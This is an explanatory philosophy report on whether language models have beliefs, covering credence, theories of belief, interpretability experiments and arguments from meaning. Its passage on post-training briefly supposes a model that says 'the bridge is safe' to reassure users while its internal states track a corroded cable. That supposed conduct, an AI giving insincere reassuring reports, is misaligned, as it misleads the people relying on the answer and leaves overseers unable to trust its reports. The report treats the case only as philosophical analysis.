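# Can machines have beliefs? Belief, credence and stability in humans and artificial systems

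## The question and the notions it needs

Belief, as philosophers use the word, is the attitude of taking something to be true. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that we have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can believe something without thinking about it at the time, and calling it a belief does not imply doubt. Whether machines can have beliefs is an old question, and the classic examples were thermostats and chess computers. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, report that much of that literature counted such devices as believers only on a rather undemanding view of belief, or in a borrowed sense. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the question harder to set aside because they produce fluent statements on almost any subject, and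 people usually tell each other what they believe by making statements.

For example, an engineer pastes an inspection report into a chatbot and asks whether lorries can use a certain bridge. The output is "The bridge is safe." Four things might be true of the system at that moment.

The system might store the information that the bridge is safe, but so does the file containing the inspection report. It has output the sentence, but that shows little, since the engineer could have got the same four words by asking for a line of dialogue for a dishonest contractor. It might be confident that the bridge is safe, like a person who puts the chance of a fault at one in fifty. Or it might believe that the bridge is safe, and so rely on this when working out what else is true and what to do.

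People show the same gaps. An actor speaks lines she does not believe. A commuter drives across a bridge every morning and believes it is safe, though he has never said so. An inspector can be 95% confident that the bridge's cables are sound and still not quite believe it, which is why she keeps looking. We have far more practice telling these cases apart in people than in language models.

### Propositions and attitudes

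The content of a belief is a proposition, which is a claim about how things are, as distinct from the words that express it. "The bridge is safe" and "Die Brücke ist sicher" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a relation between a thinker and a proposition, and belief is one of many. An engineer can believe that the bridge is safe, hope that it is, doubt it, or suppose it for the sake of a calculation.

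The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are supposed to fit the world, from desires, which are satisfied when the world comes to fit them. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge she believed was safe should change her mind, but if she wants the bridge to be safe, she should have the crack repaired.

This matters for machines because a system could represent the proposition without believing it. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the philosopher David Chalmers, uses the example of a claim about a group's success. Even if researchers establish that an AI system represents the claim, it could be functioning as a goal, as part of the system's picture of the world, as something the system assigns a probability, or as a mere supposition. Similarly, finding "the bridge is safe" inside the chatbot would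 not show which of these roles it plays.

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists identify belief by the role it plays. On Mandelbaum and Ballarini's account, evidence typically causes a belief, the belief leads a person to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if it were true, and she treats it as a fixed point when she reasons about related matters. Theories of belief differ on how much of this role a state must play to count as a belief, and on whether there has to be an inner state at all.

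Beliefs also differ in how available they are. An occurrent belief is one that a person is currently thinking about, while a standing belief is stored in memory. A tacit belief is one that the person has never considered but would accept at once, because it follows easily from what she already thinks. For example, an engineer has presumably never asked herself whether her bridge is made of cheese, but she would immediately agree that it isn't. Much of what a language model can output looks more like a tacit belief, because the model produces it on request even though no sentence in its training text contained it. So the lack of a stored sentence does not by itself show that a system lacks the belief.

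The phrase "I believe" does not help much either. According to the same article, people use it in English and many other languages either to profess a strong, faith-like conviction or to signal that they are unsure. A chatbot trained on human text will reproduce both uses, so "I believe the bridge is safe" is hardly better evidence of belief than "The bridge is safe".

So far we have treated belief as all-or-nothing. A person can believe a proposition, disbelieve it (believe its negation), or suspend judgement about it. Believing in this sense is called outright belief. Credence is degree of confidence, which philosophers represent by a number from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain has a credence of 0.25 that it will rain. Philosophers disagree about how outright belief and credence are related.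 The simplest proposal, the Lockean thesis, is that a person believes a proposition when their credence in it reaches a certain threshold.

### Possible worlds and probability

Both kinds of attitude are easier to handle with a model of what propositions are, and the usual model uses possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a possible world can be a complete specification of just those features of reality that matter in the context. Suppose only two things matter about the bridge, its cables and its deck, and each is either in good order or not, so there are four worlds. The last column of the table gives an engineer's credence in each.

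| World | Cables | Deck | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | sound | sound | 0.90 |
| w2 | sound | cracked | 0.05 |
| w3 | corroded | sound | 0.04 |
| w4 | corroded | cracked | 0.01 |

A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true. "The cables are sound" is the set {w1, w2}. If the bridge is safe exactly when both parts are in order, "the bridge is safe" is {w1}. Logical relations are then relations between sets. One proposition entails another when every world in the first is also in the second, so "the bridge is safe" entails "the cables are sound". The negation of a proposition is the set of all worlds not in it, and the conjunction of two propositions is the set of worlds they share.

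A known problem with the model is that sentences true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition. Suppose a bridge is safe exactly when its cables are not corroded and its deck is not cracked. Then "the bridge is safe" and "it is not the case that the cables are corroded or the deck is cracked" express the same proposition, though a tired reader might accept one and hesitate over the other. Most formal theories require a rational thinker to take the same attitude to both, which assumes that she sees every logical connection. Real people do not, and we cannot assume that language models do.

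Credences obey the probability axioms when they meet three conditions. Here Pr(A) is the credence in a proposition A, and W is the set of all worlds.

- Pr(A) ≥ 0: no credence is negative.
- Pr(W) = 1: it is certain that one of the worlds is the actual one.
- Pr(A ∪ B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) whenever A and B have no world in common: the credence that one or other of two incompatible propositions is true is the sum of the credences in each.

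The engineer's credences satisfy the probability axioms. Her credence that exactly one part is faulty is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09. Her credences that the bridge is safe (0.90) and that it is unsafe (0.10) sum to 1. The axioms also imply that nobody should be more confident of a proposition than of something it entails. The bridge being safe entails that the cables are sound, and her credence in the first (0.90) is lower than her credence in the second (0.95).

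Conditional probability expresses how confident she should be of one thing on the assumption of another. The definition is

Pr(A | B) = Pr(A ∩ B) / Pr(B),

where A ∩ B is the set of worlds in which both are true, and Pr(B) must be above zero. Suppose she considers the possibility that the deck is cracked. That strikes out w1 and w3 and leaves w2 and w4, whose credences add up to 0.06. Corroded cables account for 0.01 of this. Her credence in corroded cables given a cracked deck is therefore 0.01 / 0.06, or about 0.17, where without that assumption it was 0.05. On the standard rule for changing credences, called conditionalization, 0.17 is what her credence should become if she learns for certain that the deck is cracked and learns nothing else.

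Philosophers offer probability theory as a norm for credences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes explicit. The theory does not describe how people actually think. The traditional defence of the norm uses bets. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.90 that the bridge is safe and 0.30 that it is unsafe. She will pay up to 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bridge is safe, and up to 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is unsafe. If she buys both at those prices, she spends $1.20 and gets back exactly one dollar, so she loses 20 cents whether or not the bridge is safe. She still has credences, although they violate the norm.

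Betting also measures credence, though imperfectly. A cautious person turns down bets that are favourable given her credences. A mayor who dreads a closure might overpay for a bet that pays out if the bridge fails, as a form of insurance. Because of such cases, the same encyclopedia entry treats betting behaviour as a measure of credence, not as credence itself. Anyone inferring a machine's confidence from its behaviour faces the same problem.

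### What a language model is

Early work in artificial intelligence, and plenty of software since, relied on symbolic programs, which operate on discrete symbols according to explicit rules. A symbolic inspection program might contain the entry SAFE(BRIDGE-12) and a rule that any safe bridge may carry lorries. It would apply the rule in the same way whichever bridge the entry was about. One can open the program and point to the entry, but whether the entry is a belief remains an open question.

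A language model is a neural network, and it has no such entry. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain to philosophers how these systems work. A network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called a weight. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments. When text comes in, each unit computes a weighted sum of the values that reach it, transforms the result, and passes it on. The values that the units take while they process a particular text are called activations. Very roughly, the weights are what the network has retained from training, and the activations are what is going on in it now. Information about a bridge would typically be spread across many units.

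A state can also carry information that the system doesn't use. A pattern of activations might vary reliably with whether the report describes a sound bridge, even though nothing later in the network depends on that pattern. Millière and Buckner hold that a state represents something only if the system also uses the information, so that altering the state would alter the output in a way that makes sense. This condition is stricter than the "storing" at the start of the bridge example, but a state can meet it without being a belief.

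The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position, it computes the next-token distribution, which gives a probability for every token that might come next, given all the tokens before it. A program then picks a token, often with an element of chance, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. After "The bridge is", the distribution might give 0.6 to "safe", 0.2 to "sound" and 0.1 to "closed". The 0.6 is the probability that the text continues with "safe", rather than a credence that the bridge is safe. Continuing with "sound" would make much the same claim about the bridge, yet it has a separate probability. If the text so far were the opening of a disaster film, the probabilities would be different and would have nothing to do with the state of any bridge.

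Training has two stages. Pretraining adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in a huge amount of text and code. The resulting network continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with examples of prompts and good responses, then with human rankings of its outputs, which favour answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. The confident tone of "The bridge is safe" may therefore come partly from the inspection report and partly from what human raters liked.

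The context is the text the network receives as input, including the user's messages, any documents, and the system's own earlier output. An instance is one running conversation or process, consisting of the fixed weights and a particular context. A company can run thousands of instances of a model at once. If one instance has a report of cracked cables in its context and another has only the builder's brochure, they may give opposite answers about the same bridge although their weights are identical. It is not obvious which of these things "it" refers to in the question "does it believe that the bridge is safe?"

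Many recent models also write out a passage of reasoning before they answer. This text enters the context, where it can influence later output, and models that produce it do better on problems that need several steps. Millière and Buckner give reasons for caution about treating the passage as an explanation of the answer. Researchers have found that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that models can even do better after training on steps that are invalid or make no sense. A line such as "the load rating is adequate, so the bridge is safe" might describe how the system reached its answer, or it might be more output that needs explaining.

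### Having a belief and having a rational one

Whether the chatbot believes that the bridge is safe is a separate question from whether it ought to believe this. A man who decides by tossing a coin that the bridge is safe, and drives his family over it, believes it is safe without justification. His neighbour has read three careful inspection reports but never put them together. She has excellent grounds for believing that the bridge is safe, but she may not believe it.

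The question of attribution is whether a system has a given belief, while the normative question is whether a belief is rational or justified. There is no agreed test for attribution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial, partly because it risks treating them as more human than they are. The paper represents an AI system's beliefs as a causal model of the world and takes no stand on whether the system has a mind or is conscious. This is a reasonable approach for technical work, but a sceptic could accept all the paper's theorems without accepting that machines have beliefs.

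This report looks most closely at Hannes Leitgeb's and Martin Smith's accounts of rational belief, which both address the normative question. *The Stability of Belief* (Leitgeb 2017) presents what its publisher calls a "joint normative theory" of all-or-nothing belief and degrees of belief. The theory concerns how the two should fit together in a rational thinker, and its key idea is that rational belief goes with a stably high credence. In *Between probability and certainty*, Smith (2016) argues that a belief is justified only if the evidence makes the falsity of the proposition abnormal, meaning that it would call for explanation. He argues that evidence can make a proposition extremely probable without doing this.

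Neither account is enough on its own to determine whether a system has beliefs. A system could meet the standards for rational belief without believing anything, or believe a great deal and meet none of them. The four numbers in the engineer's table satisfy the probability axioms, and one could easily choose them to satisfy Leitgeb's conditions too, but a table on a sheet of paper is not confident of anything. The coin-tosser fails Smith's test but still has a belief. To use either account for this purpose, one needs a further premise connecting rationality with having beliefs. Some theories of belief include such a premise, and others contradict it.

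## What makes a state a belief

Two people could know everything about how a chatbot works and still disagree about whether it believes that the bridge is safe, because they disagree about what belief is. Representationalists think that a believer must have a certain kind of internal state. Dispositionalists think that belief depends on what the believer would do, infer and perhaps feel in various circumstances. Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs if attributing them makes the best sense of its behaviour.

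Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. A functionalist therefore has no reason to rule out beliefs in silicon. But functionalism alone does not decide between the three theories.

We can apply each theory to the same three machines. The first is a thermostat, which the computer scientist John McCarthy used in 1979 to argue that even very simple machines can have beliefs. As the room cools, its metal strip bends until it closes a circuit and turns on the heating. The belief it might have is that the room is too cold. The second is a rule-based program that diagnoses faults in bridges. An inspector types in measurements, and the program applies a rule such as "a cable that has lost a tenth of its thickness is corroded". It stores the entry CORRODED(CABLE-3), then applies another rule to that entry and recommends closing the bridge.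 The third is a current language model that has the same measurements in its context, outputs that cable 3 is corroded, and answers follow-up questions. The belief that the program and the language model might have is that cable 3 is corroded.

### An inner state with the right content and role

According to representationalism, a system believes p if and only if it has an internal state that represents p and plays the causal role of a belief. Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, held that these states are sentences in a language of thought and that they count as beliefs because of how the rest of the system uses them.

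A representationalist therefore has to explain both what makes a state a belief and what gives it its content. Philosophers don't agree on how to explain content. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) look for evidence that language models meet each of the conditions set by various theories.

On informational accounts, a state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske holds that a state carries the information that p when, given certain background conditions, the probability of p given the state is 1. Others only require the state to make p more probable. The main example here is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. Simple classifiers called probes could classify each square as black, white or empty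 from the model's activations alone, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models face no special barrier on informational accounts.

A powerful enough probe, however, could reconstruct the board from a record of the moves alone, even if the network never did. Fodor also required representations to have causal powers, and editing experiments provide evidence that Othello-GPT's do. When researchers altered the network's activations to match a different board, its predicted moves changed accordingly. The paper again concludes that the network meets the requirement.

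Fodor also required representations to affect behaviour in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning, and the evidence that language models meet this condition is more mixed. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 short stories about home-made objects and asked whether each one counted as, say, a mop. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to the object's physical structure and how someone used it than to what its maker had in mind. But models that have learned "A is B" can fail on "B is A", and Othello-GPT may choose its moves by thousands of narrow rules of thumb. Goldstein and Levinstein still think that language models meet the condition, but allow that there may be no fact of the matter about how closely a system has to approximate human reasoning.

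On structural accounts, inner states represent things only if the relations among the states mirror the relations among those things, as on a map. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples of how to name the 1's position. After examples of only northerly and easterly positions, the model could name southerly and westerly ones, and it could still name positions when the experimenters rotated all the directions. It seems to have already had the layout of the compass and needed only to learn how to apply it to the grids. Goldstein and Levinstein accept this as evidence of structure, but note that structure alone cannot determine what a state represents, because many different things can share the same structure.

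Teleosemantic accounts hold that a state's content depends on its function, which in turn depends on selection. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because earlier toads with such states caught more flies. Training a network is also a kind of selection, since it retains weights that reduce prediction error. Unlike mutations, adjustments in training are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this should matter to a teleosemantic theory.

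This is good evidence that language models can represent things. It is weaker evidence that any given chatbot represents that cable 3 is corroded, because the evidence for the various conditions comes from different networks and different subjects, some of them simple and well defined, such as board games.

A thermostat meets some of these conditions. The bend in its metal strip carries information about the temperature and turns on the heating, and a designer gave it that function. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, even if it lacks propositional attitudes in the ordinary sense. But the thermostat clearly doesn't reason, because the bend never combines with another state to produce a conclusion.

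The diagnostic program is the closest of the three to Fodor's picture, because it has a discrete entry that combines with rules to produce further entries and a recommendation. The case for calling the entry a belief is weakest on content. The program would run exactly as before if the programmer replaced CORRODED with G17 throughout, so one might think the entry is about corrosion only because of the people who read and write it. A defender of the informational account could reply that the entry still varies with the condition of real cables, through the inspector.

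With the language model, the doubts are more about the role its representations play. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that even for Fodor, beliefs generally work together with desires to guide behaviour, and it isn't clear that a model's representations do this. One might also require the system to mark some of its representations as true and to use the mark in producing its output. They regard it as unsettled whether language models meet this requirement. They think representationalists will find machines easier to assess than interpretationists will, because researchers can inspect everything that goes on inside a network.

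### Dispositions to act, infer and feel

Dispositionalists hold that a system believes p if and only if it has, across a wide range of circumstances, the dispositions characteristic of someone who believes p. They do not require any particular inner state. Behaviourists count only dispositions to outward behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a broader version of dispositionalism in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*.

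His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who has this belief will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste if she wears them. These dispositions hold other things being equal, so a believer may keep quiet to spare the friend's feelings. The belief is just the whole pattern of these dispositions, some of which concern behaviour, some conscious experience, and some the conclusions a person would draw.

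Schwitzgebel calls this view superficialism because it holds that surface facts determine what someone believes. He counts conscious experience as part of the surface, but not brain states or low-level architecture. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but a creature with a completely different brain and the same dispositions would be just as extraverted.

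Schwitzgebel also has a practical argument. Suppose that some people had a very different inner architecture but acted, felt and reasoned as everyone else does. If we said that Trina believes the dungarees are hideous while Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would still want a word for what they have in common. We would use that word more than either of the others, partly because we rarely know the architecture of people we have just met. He thinks that "belief" is, or should be, that word. Critics such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a scientific account has to describe the underlying architecture. Schwitzgebel thinks this would give them a science of human or mammalian belief, which would not help with aliens or machines.

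Because his account includes conscious experience, he cannot say whether a machine believes anything without knowing whether it is conscious, and he expects that dispute to last a long time. In the meantime he offers belief*, pronounced "belief-star", which is belief without any commitment to consciousness. Roughly, a language model has the belief* that p if:

- it consistently outputs p, or something to that effect, when someone asks about it directly;
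- it frequently does so when p is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely outputs the negation of p, professes ignorance about p, or denies what plainly follows from p;
- when p and its other beliefs* plainly imply some q that matters to what it is writing, it commonly outputs q or enters a state that makes q easier to output later;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against p turns up.

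In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model answered iron, then counted along the row and arrived at cobalt in the same reply. He concluded that the language models of the time generally did not meet the conditions for belief, though they were probably stable enough for common knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France. Newer models have since replaced the ones he tried, so which knowledge is stable enough will have changed, but the same conditions still apply.

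Belief* is particularly useful for explaining mistakes. Suppose a nursing robot leaves a patient's pills in a drawer and someone moves them. When the pills are due, the robot goes back to that drawer. The natural explanation is that it believes* the pills are there, especially if it also tells people so and starts searching when it finds the drawer empty.

The thermostat has very little of the pattern. A person who believes that a room is too cold might turn on the heating, but she might also put on a jumper, complain, or check whether a window is open. The thermostat can only turn on the heating. The diagnostic program has more of the pattern, since it reports the corrosion and concludes that the bridge should close, but it will conclude nothing about the school bus that crosses at eight unless someone has written a rule about buses. A dispositionalist can call the program an in-between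 case, like a man who is outgoing only at work.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes wide dispositionalism, on which conscious experience matters to whether a system has beliefs, from narrow dispositionalism, on which it does not. The paper concludes that language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires on every viable narrow theory. It also concludes that simpler systems that produce no language have them on many of these theories, and that most theories of belief do not require consciousness.

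### The best interpretation

Interpretationists hold that a system believes p if and only if the interpretation that best predicts and makes rational sense of its behaviour includes the belief that p. An interpretation has to assign beliefs and desires together, because the same action can fit different combinations of them. An engineer who closes a bridge might believe that it is unsafe and want to protect drivers, or believe that it is safe and want to embarrass the mayor. An interpreter has to use her other actions to tell which. Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, says that someone who believes p tends to act in ways that would get her what she wants if p and her other beliefs were all true.

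Interpretationists differ over what the interpreter may use. As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* recounts, Donald Davidson restricted the interpreter to behaviour. David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about a person, including what goes on inside their head. Daniel Dennett's version relies on prediction. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting what it will do by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Dennett counts anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system (quoted in List 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*).

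According to interpretationism, a system must be at least roughly rational to have beliefs, because the best interpretation has to make rational sense of it. If a system's outputs fitted no sensible combination of beliefs and desires, an interpretationist would conclude that it had neither, while a representationalist could say that it had many beliefs but managed them badly.

The intentional stance works on a thermostat, but it yields few predictions. Supposing that the thermostat believes the room is too cold lets us predict that the heating will come on, but anyone who has seen the metal strip can predict that just as easily. An interpretationist can still allow that such simple systems have beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that the view requires patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole, but not consciousness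 or any particular inner states. The stance is more useful for the diagnostic program. A user who has never read its rules can predict its recommendations by supposing that it believes the measurements and wants to prevent a collapse. But she would also expect a warning after entering that a ship has hit one of the piers, and the program would not give one because it has no rule about ships.

Whether a language model has beliefs depends largely on whether it acts at all. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that it only produces text. They reply that some models control robots, as when Google's PaLM-E fetches a bag of crisps with a robotic arm, and that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also discuss the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. An early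 version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had previously played the responder, which suggests some grasp of the other player's position. Coding agents are better evidence, because they divide a task into parts, write and test code, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the code and a desire to finish the job.

The paper also lists reasons for caution. The user supplies the agent's goal. Many agents start each session with no memory of the last, so they do not build up a lasting set of beliefs. Their behaviour also has several sources, including pretraining, post-training, and instructions from the developer and the user, and these may not produce one coherent set of desires. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat it as an open question whether language models have the dispositions to act that belief requires.

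Some philosophers think interpretationism is too permissive. List observes that Dennett's definition makes agency seem to depend largely on the observer. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that interpretationism ascribes mental states to artificial systems that lack them. This objection needs independent support, because a convinced interpretationist will say that a system that passes the test is a believer.

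### Setting the theories aside

Researchers who want to describe a model's states today can't wait for philosophers to agree on what a belief is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers suggests treating the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer in p. This leaves open whether the quasi-belief is also a belief. An interpretationist who relies on behaviour alone will think it always is, while a representationalist will want to examine the system's internal states first. Schwitzgebel's term belief* is less neutral, because it leaves out consciousness but keeps the rest of a dispositional theory of belief.

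*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that behaviour alone cannot show whether quasi-beliefs are genuine, at least for anyone who thinks genuine belief requires more than behaviour. The paper also describes a difficulty peculiar to language models, which, unlike animals, learn to show signs of pain by imitating creatures in pain. A similar worry applies to signs of belief.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026), with knowledge, beliefs and desires. They start from everyday observations, for instance that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then assume that mental capacities are connected, so that a system that can do these things also has beliefs, desires and other mental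 states. They insist that the argument does not depend on functionalism.

They also accuse sceptics of two fallacies. One is moving from "language models are autocomplete" to "language models are just autocomplete". A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The other is treating poor performance as evidence that there is no mind at all. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. The second point is a fair warning about cases like the manganese question, although a dispositionalist can still say that a model that keeps changing its answer has no belief about manganese.

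Cappelen and Dever rely heavily on the initial observations. A sceptic will say that we observe only the output "Paris", and that "it understood the question" is already an interpretation. Cappelen and Dever spend two chapters defending the observations, and argue against reading them as loose talk or pretence. Goldstein and Levinstein instead start from existing theories of belief and apply them to the machine, which makes their conclusions more tentative but easier for an opponent to check.

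### A lookup table and an idle state

The philosopher Ned Block made famous the hypothetical case of a machine that contains only an enormous table. The table lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length, and the machine finds the conversation so far and outputs the reply next to it. Nobody could build this machine, because the table would be too large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible strings of 1,000 words is a 1 followed by 4,000 zeros, while the number of atoms in the observable universe is roughly a 1 followed by 80 zeros. A theory of belief should still imply some answer about whether the machine has beliefs.

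A representationalist will deny that the machine has beliefs, because if two conversations reach the subject of cable 3 by different routes, the machine looks up two unrelated entries, and no state representing the corrosion guides both replies. A behaviourist who thinks linguistic behaviour is enough for belief will say that the machine does have beliefs. Schwitzgebel makes the same point about behaviourism with an imaginary being made of solid balsa wood, which would share all the beliefs of any person whose behaviour it always matched. On his own theory, a lookup table without conscious experience would be at most an in-between case of belief, but it would seem to meet his conditions for belief*.

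Interpretationists disagree about whether a lookup table that behaves like a believer has beliefs. Davidson's interpreter sees only the behaviour and has no grounds for denying that it does, whereas Lewis's could open the machine and look for a better explanation. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holds that the right input-output architecture is enough for a mind, whatever internal structure supports it. If a lookup table can have that architecture, its monotonous interior is no objection. Cappelen and Dever can deny that the table has beliefs even if it converses well, because they treat conversation as fallible evidence of belief and do not define belief in terms of it.

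Some sceptics suspect that language models work like lookup tables, storing a vast number of memorised answers. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, who trained a network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. At first the network answered the sums it had trained on perfectly but did poorly on new ones. Later in training it learned a general method, did well on new sums too, and lost the memorised answers. Othello-GPT played equally well in a quarter of the possible games that experimenters had left out of its training. Both networks are small and have a single task, so these results show that training can produce something better than a lookup table, but not how much of a chatbot's output comes from more than lookup.

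In the opposite case, a system has the right inner state but not the behaviour to match. Something in it represents that cable 3 is corroded, yet it never mentions corrosion and would let lorries cross the bridge. If the state has no effects at all, the theories agree that it isn't a belief, because even representationalists require a role as well as content. They disagree if the state feeds into inferences that never affect the output. A representationalist can call this a belief. Schwitzgebel considers a creature built as much like us as possible but with none of the dispositions that go with finding plaid dungarees hideous, and he thinks it plainly does not find them hideous. He makes an exception when something such as paralysis excuses the inaction. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour would find nothing for the belief to explain.

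A milder version of this could easily arise in a language model. Suppose post-training favoured reassuring answers, so the model outputs "The bridge is safe". Its activations still track the cable's corrosion, and they lead it to include new cables in the repair budget. A representationalist could say that the model believes the cable is corroded and that its answer is insincere. A dispositionalist would consider both the answer and the budget, and might call this an in-between case of belief.

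### Disagreements about machines and about belief

Millière and Buckner trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. One way to distinguish these disagreements from disputes about the machine itself is to ask whether learning more about the machine could settle them. It could not settle whether the lookup table has beliefs, since we already know by stipulation how the table works. It also could not settle whether producing text is enough for belief. Schwitzgebel notes that if belief requires dispositions to bodily action in the world we share, a text-only model cannot believe anything, however good its answers are. By studying a machine further, we might learn something about whether it is conscious, but not whether belief requires consciousness.

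Other disagreements are about machines themselves. One is whether the state that tracks the corrosion in one conversation also operates when the user words the question differently. Another is whether altering that state changes the model's advice along with its description of the cable. Both matter on all three theories, because a representationalist needs the state to play a steady role, a dispositionalist needs the dispositions to hold across many circumstances, and an interpretationist needs a pattern to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they want researchers to measure how much a model's behaviour changes with the prompt.

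## Arguments that machines do not believe

Some philosophers think we can rule out beliefs in a language model without measuring how steady its answers are. They argue that the model lacks something every believer needs: contact with the world, a concern for truth, a commitment to getting things right, or consciousness. Each argument combines a premise about belief with a premise about machines, so a critic can dispute either one.

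### Words without the world

The chatbot that outputs "The bridge is safe" has never seen a bridge. The argument from meaning starts there:

1. A system can believe that a bridge is safe only if some of its states are about bridges.
2. Its states can be about bridges only if it has had contact with something beyond text, such as bridges themselves or what people intend when they talk about them.
3. A language model has had contact only with text.
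4. So a language model does not believe that any bridge is safe.

The best-known precursor of this argument is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980. A person who speaks no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. People outside think a Chinese speaker wrote the answers, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols is never enough to understand what they mean.

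Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar thought to training. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to evoke. Text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a model trained on text alone cannot learn the relation. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk, and when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help, because it does not know what sticks or bears are. GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with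 this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear message.

Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, which counts against the prediction that a system trained on text would fail such tests. Bender and Koller could still hold that the reader supplies the meaning. Many current models also train on images, so premise 3, that they have had contact only with text, is no longer true of them.

The more fundamental objection is to premise 2. Externalists about reference hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head, especially the word's history. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, the false claim that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel proved it. If Luke texts this sentence to a friend, he has said something false about Peano, even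 though he has never met Peano and his only substantive belief about him fits Gödel better. Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the pattern would refer to nobody.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text in a model's training data also has such a history, so the model's word "Peano" might refer to Peano just as Luke's does. They think this depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, which they don't claim to have settled. They also leave open whether the model itself, and not just its words, refers to anything. This matters for belief, because a photocopied page can refer to Peano even though the photocopier has no beliefs about him. If the externalists are right, they have removed a reason to deny that language models have beliefs, but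 they haven't shown that the models have any.

One reply is that inheriting a word requires an intention. Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) bases its argument on intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a baseball bat, as everyone else can see. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must help to fix what "bat" meant. Without such intentions, they argue, there would be no fact about which kind of bat a sentence concerned.

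Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even simple, implicit intentions, because a model turns text into numbered tokens and gives "bat" the same vector (list of numbers) whichever meaning the writer had in mind. The vector is the same only at the model's first step. Millière and Buckner explain that each later layer revises it using the surrounding words, so "bat" has different activations in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This difference may not amount to an intention, but it could distinguish the two meanings.

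Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistics, a model would learn the same weights from it. An externalist would expect the same weights to be compatible with different meanings. In Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth example, people on another planet use "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knows chemistry, they have the same beliefs about their liquid as we have about ours, but their word refers to their liquid and ours refers to water.

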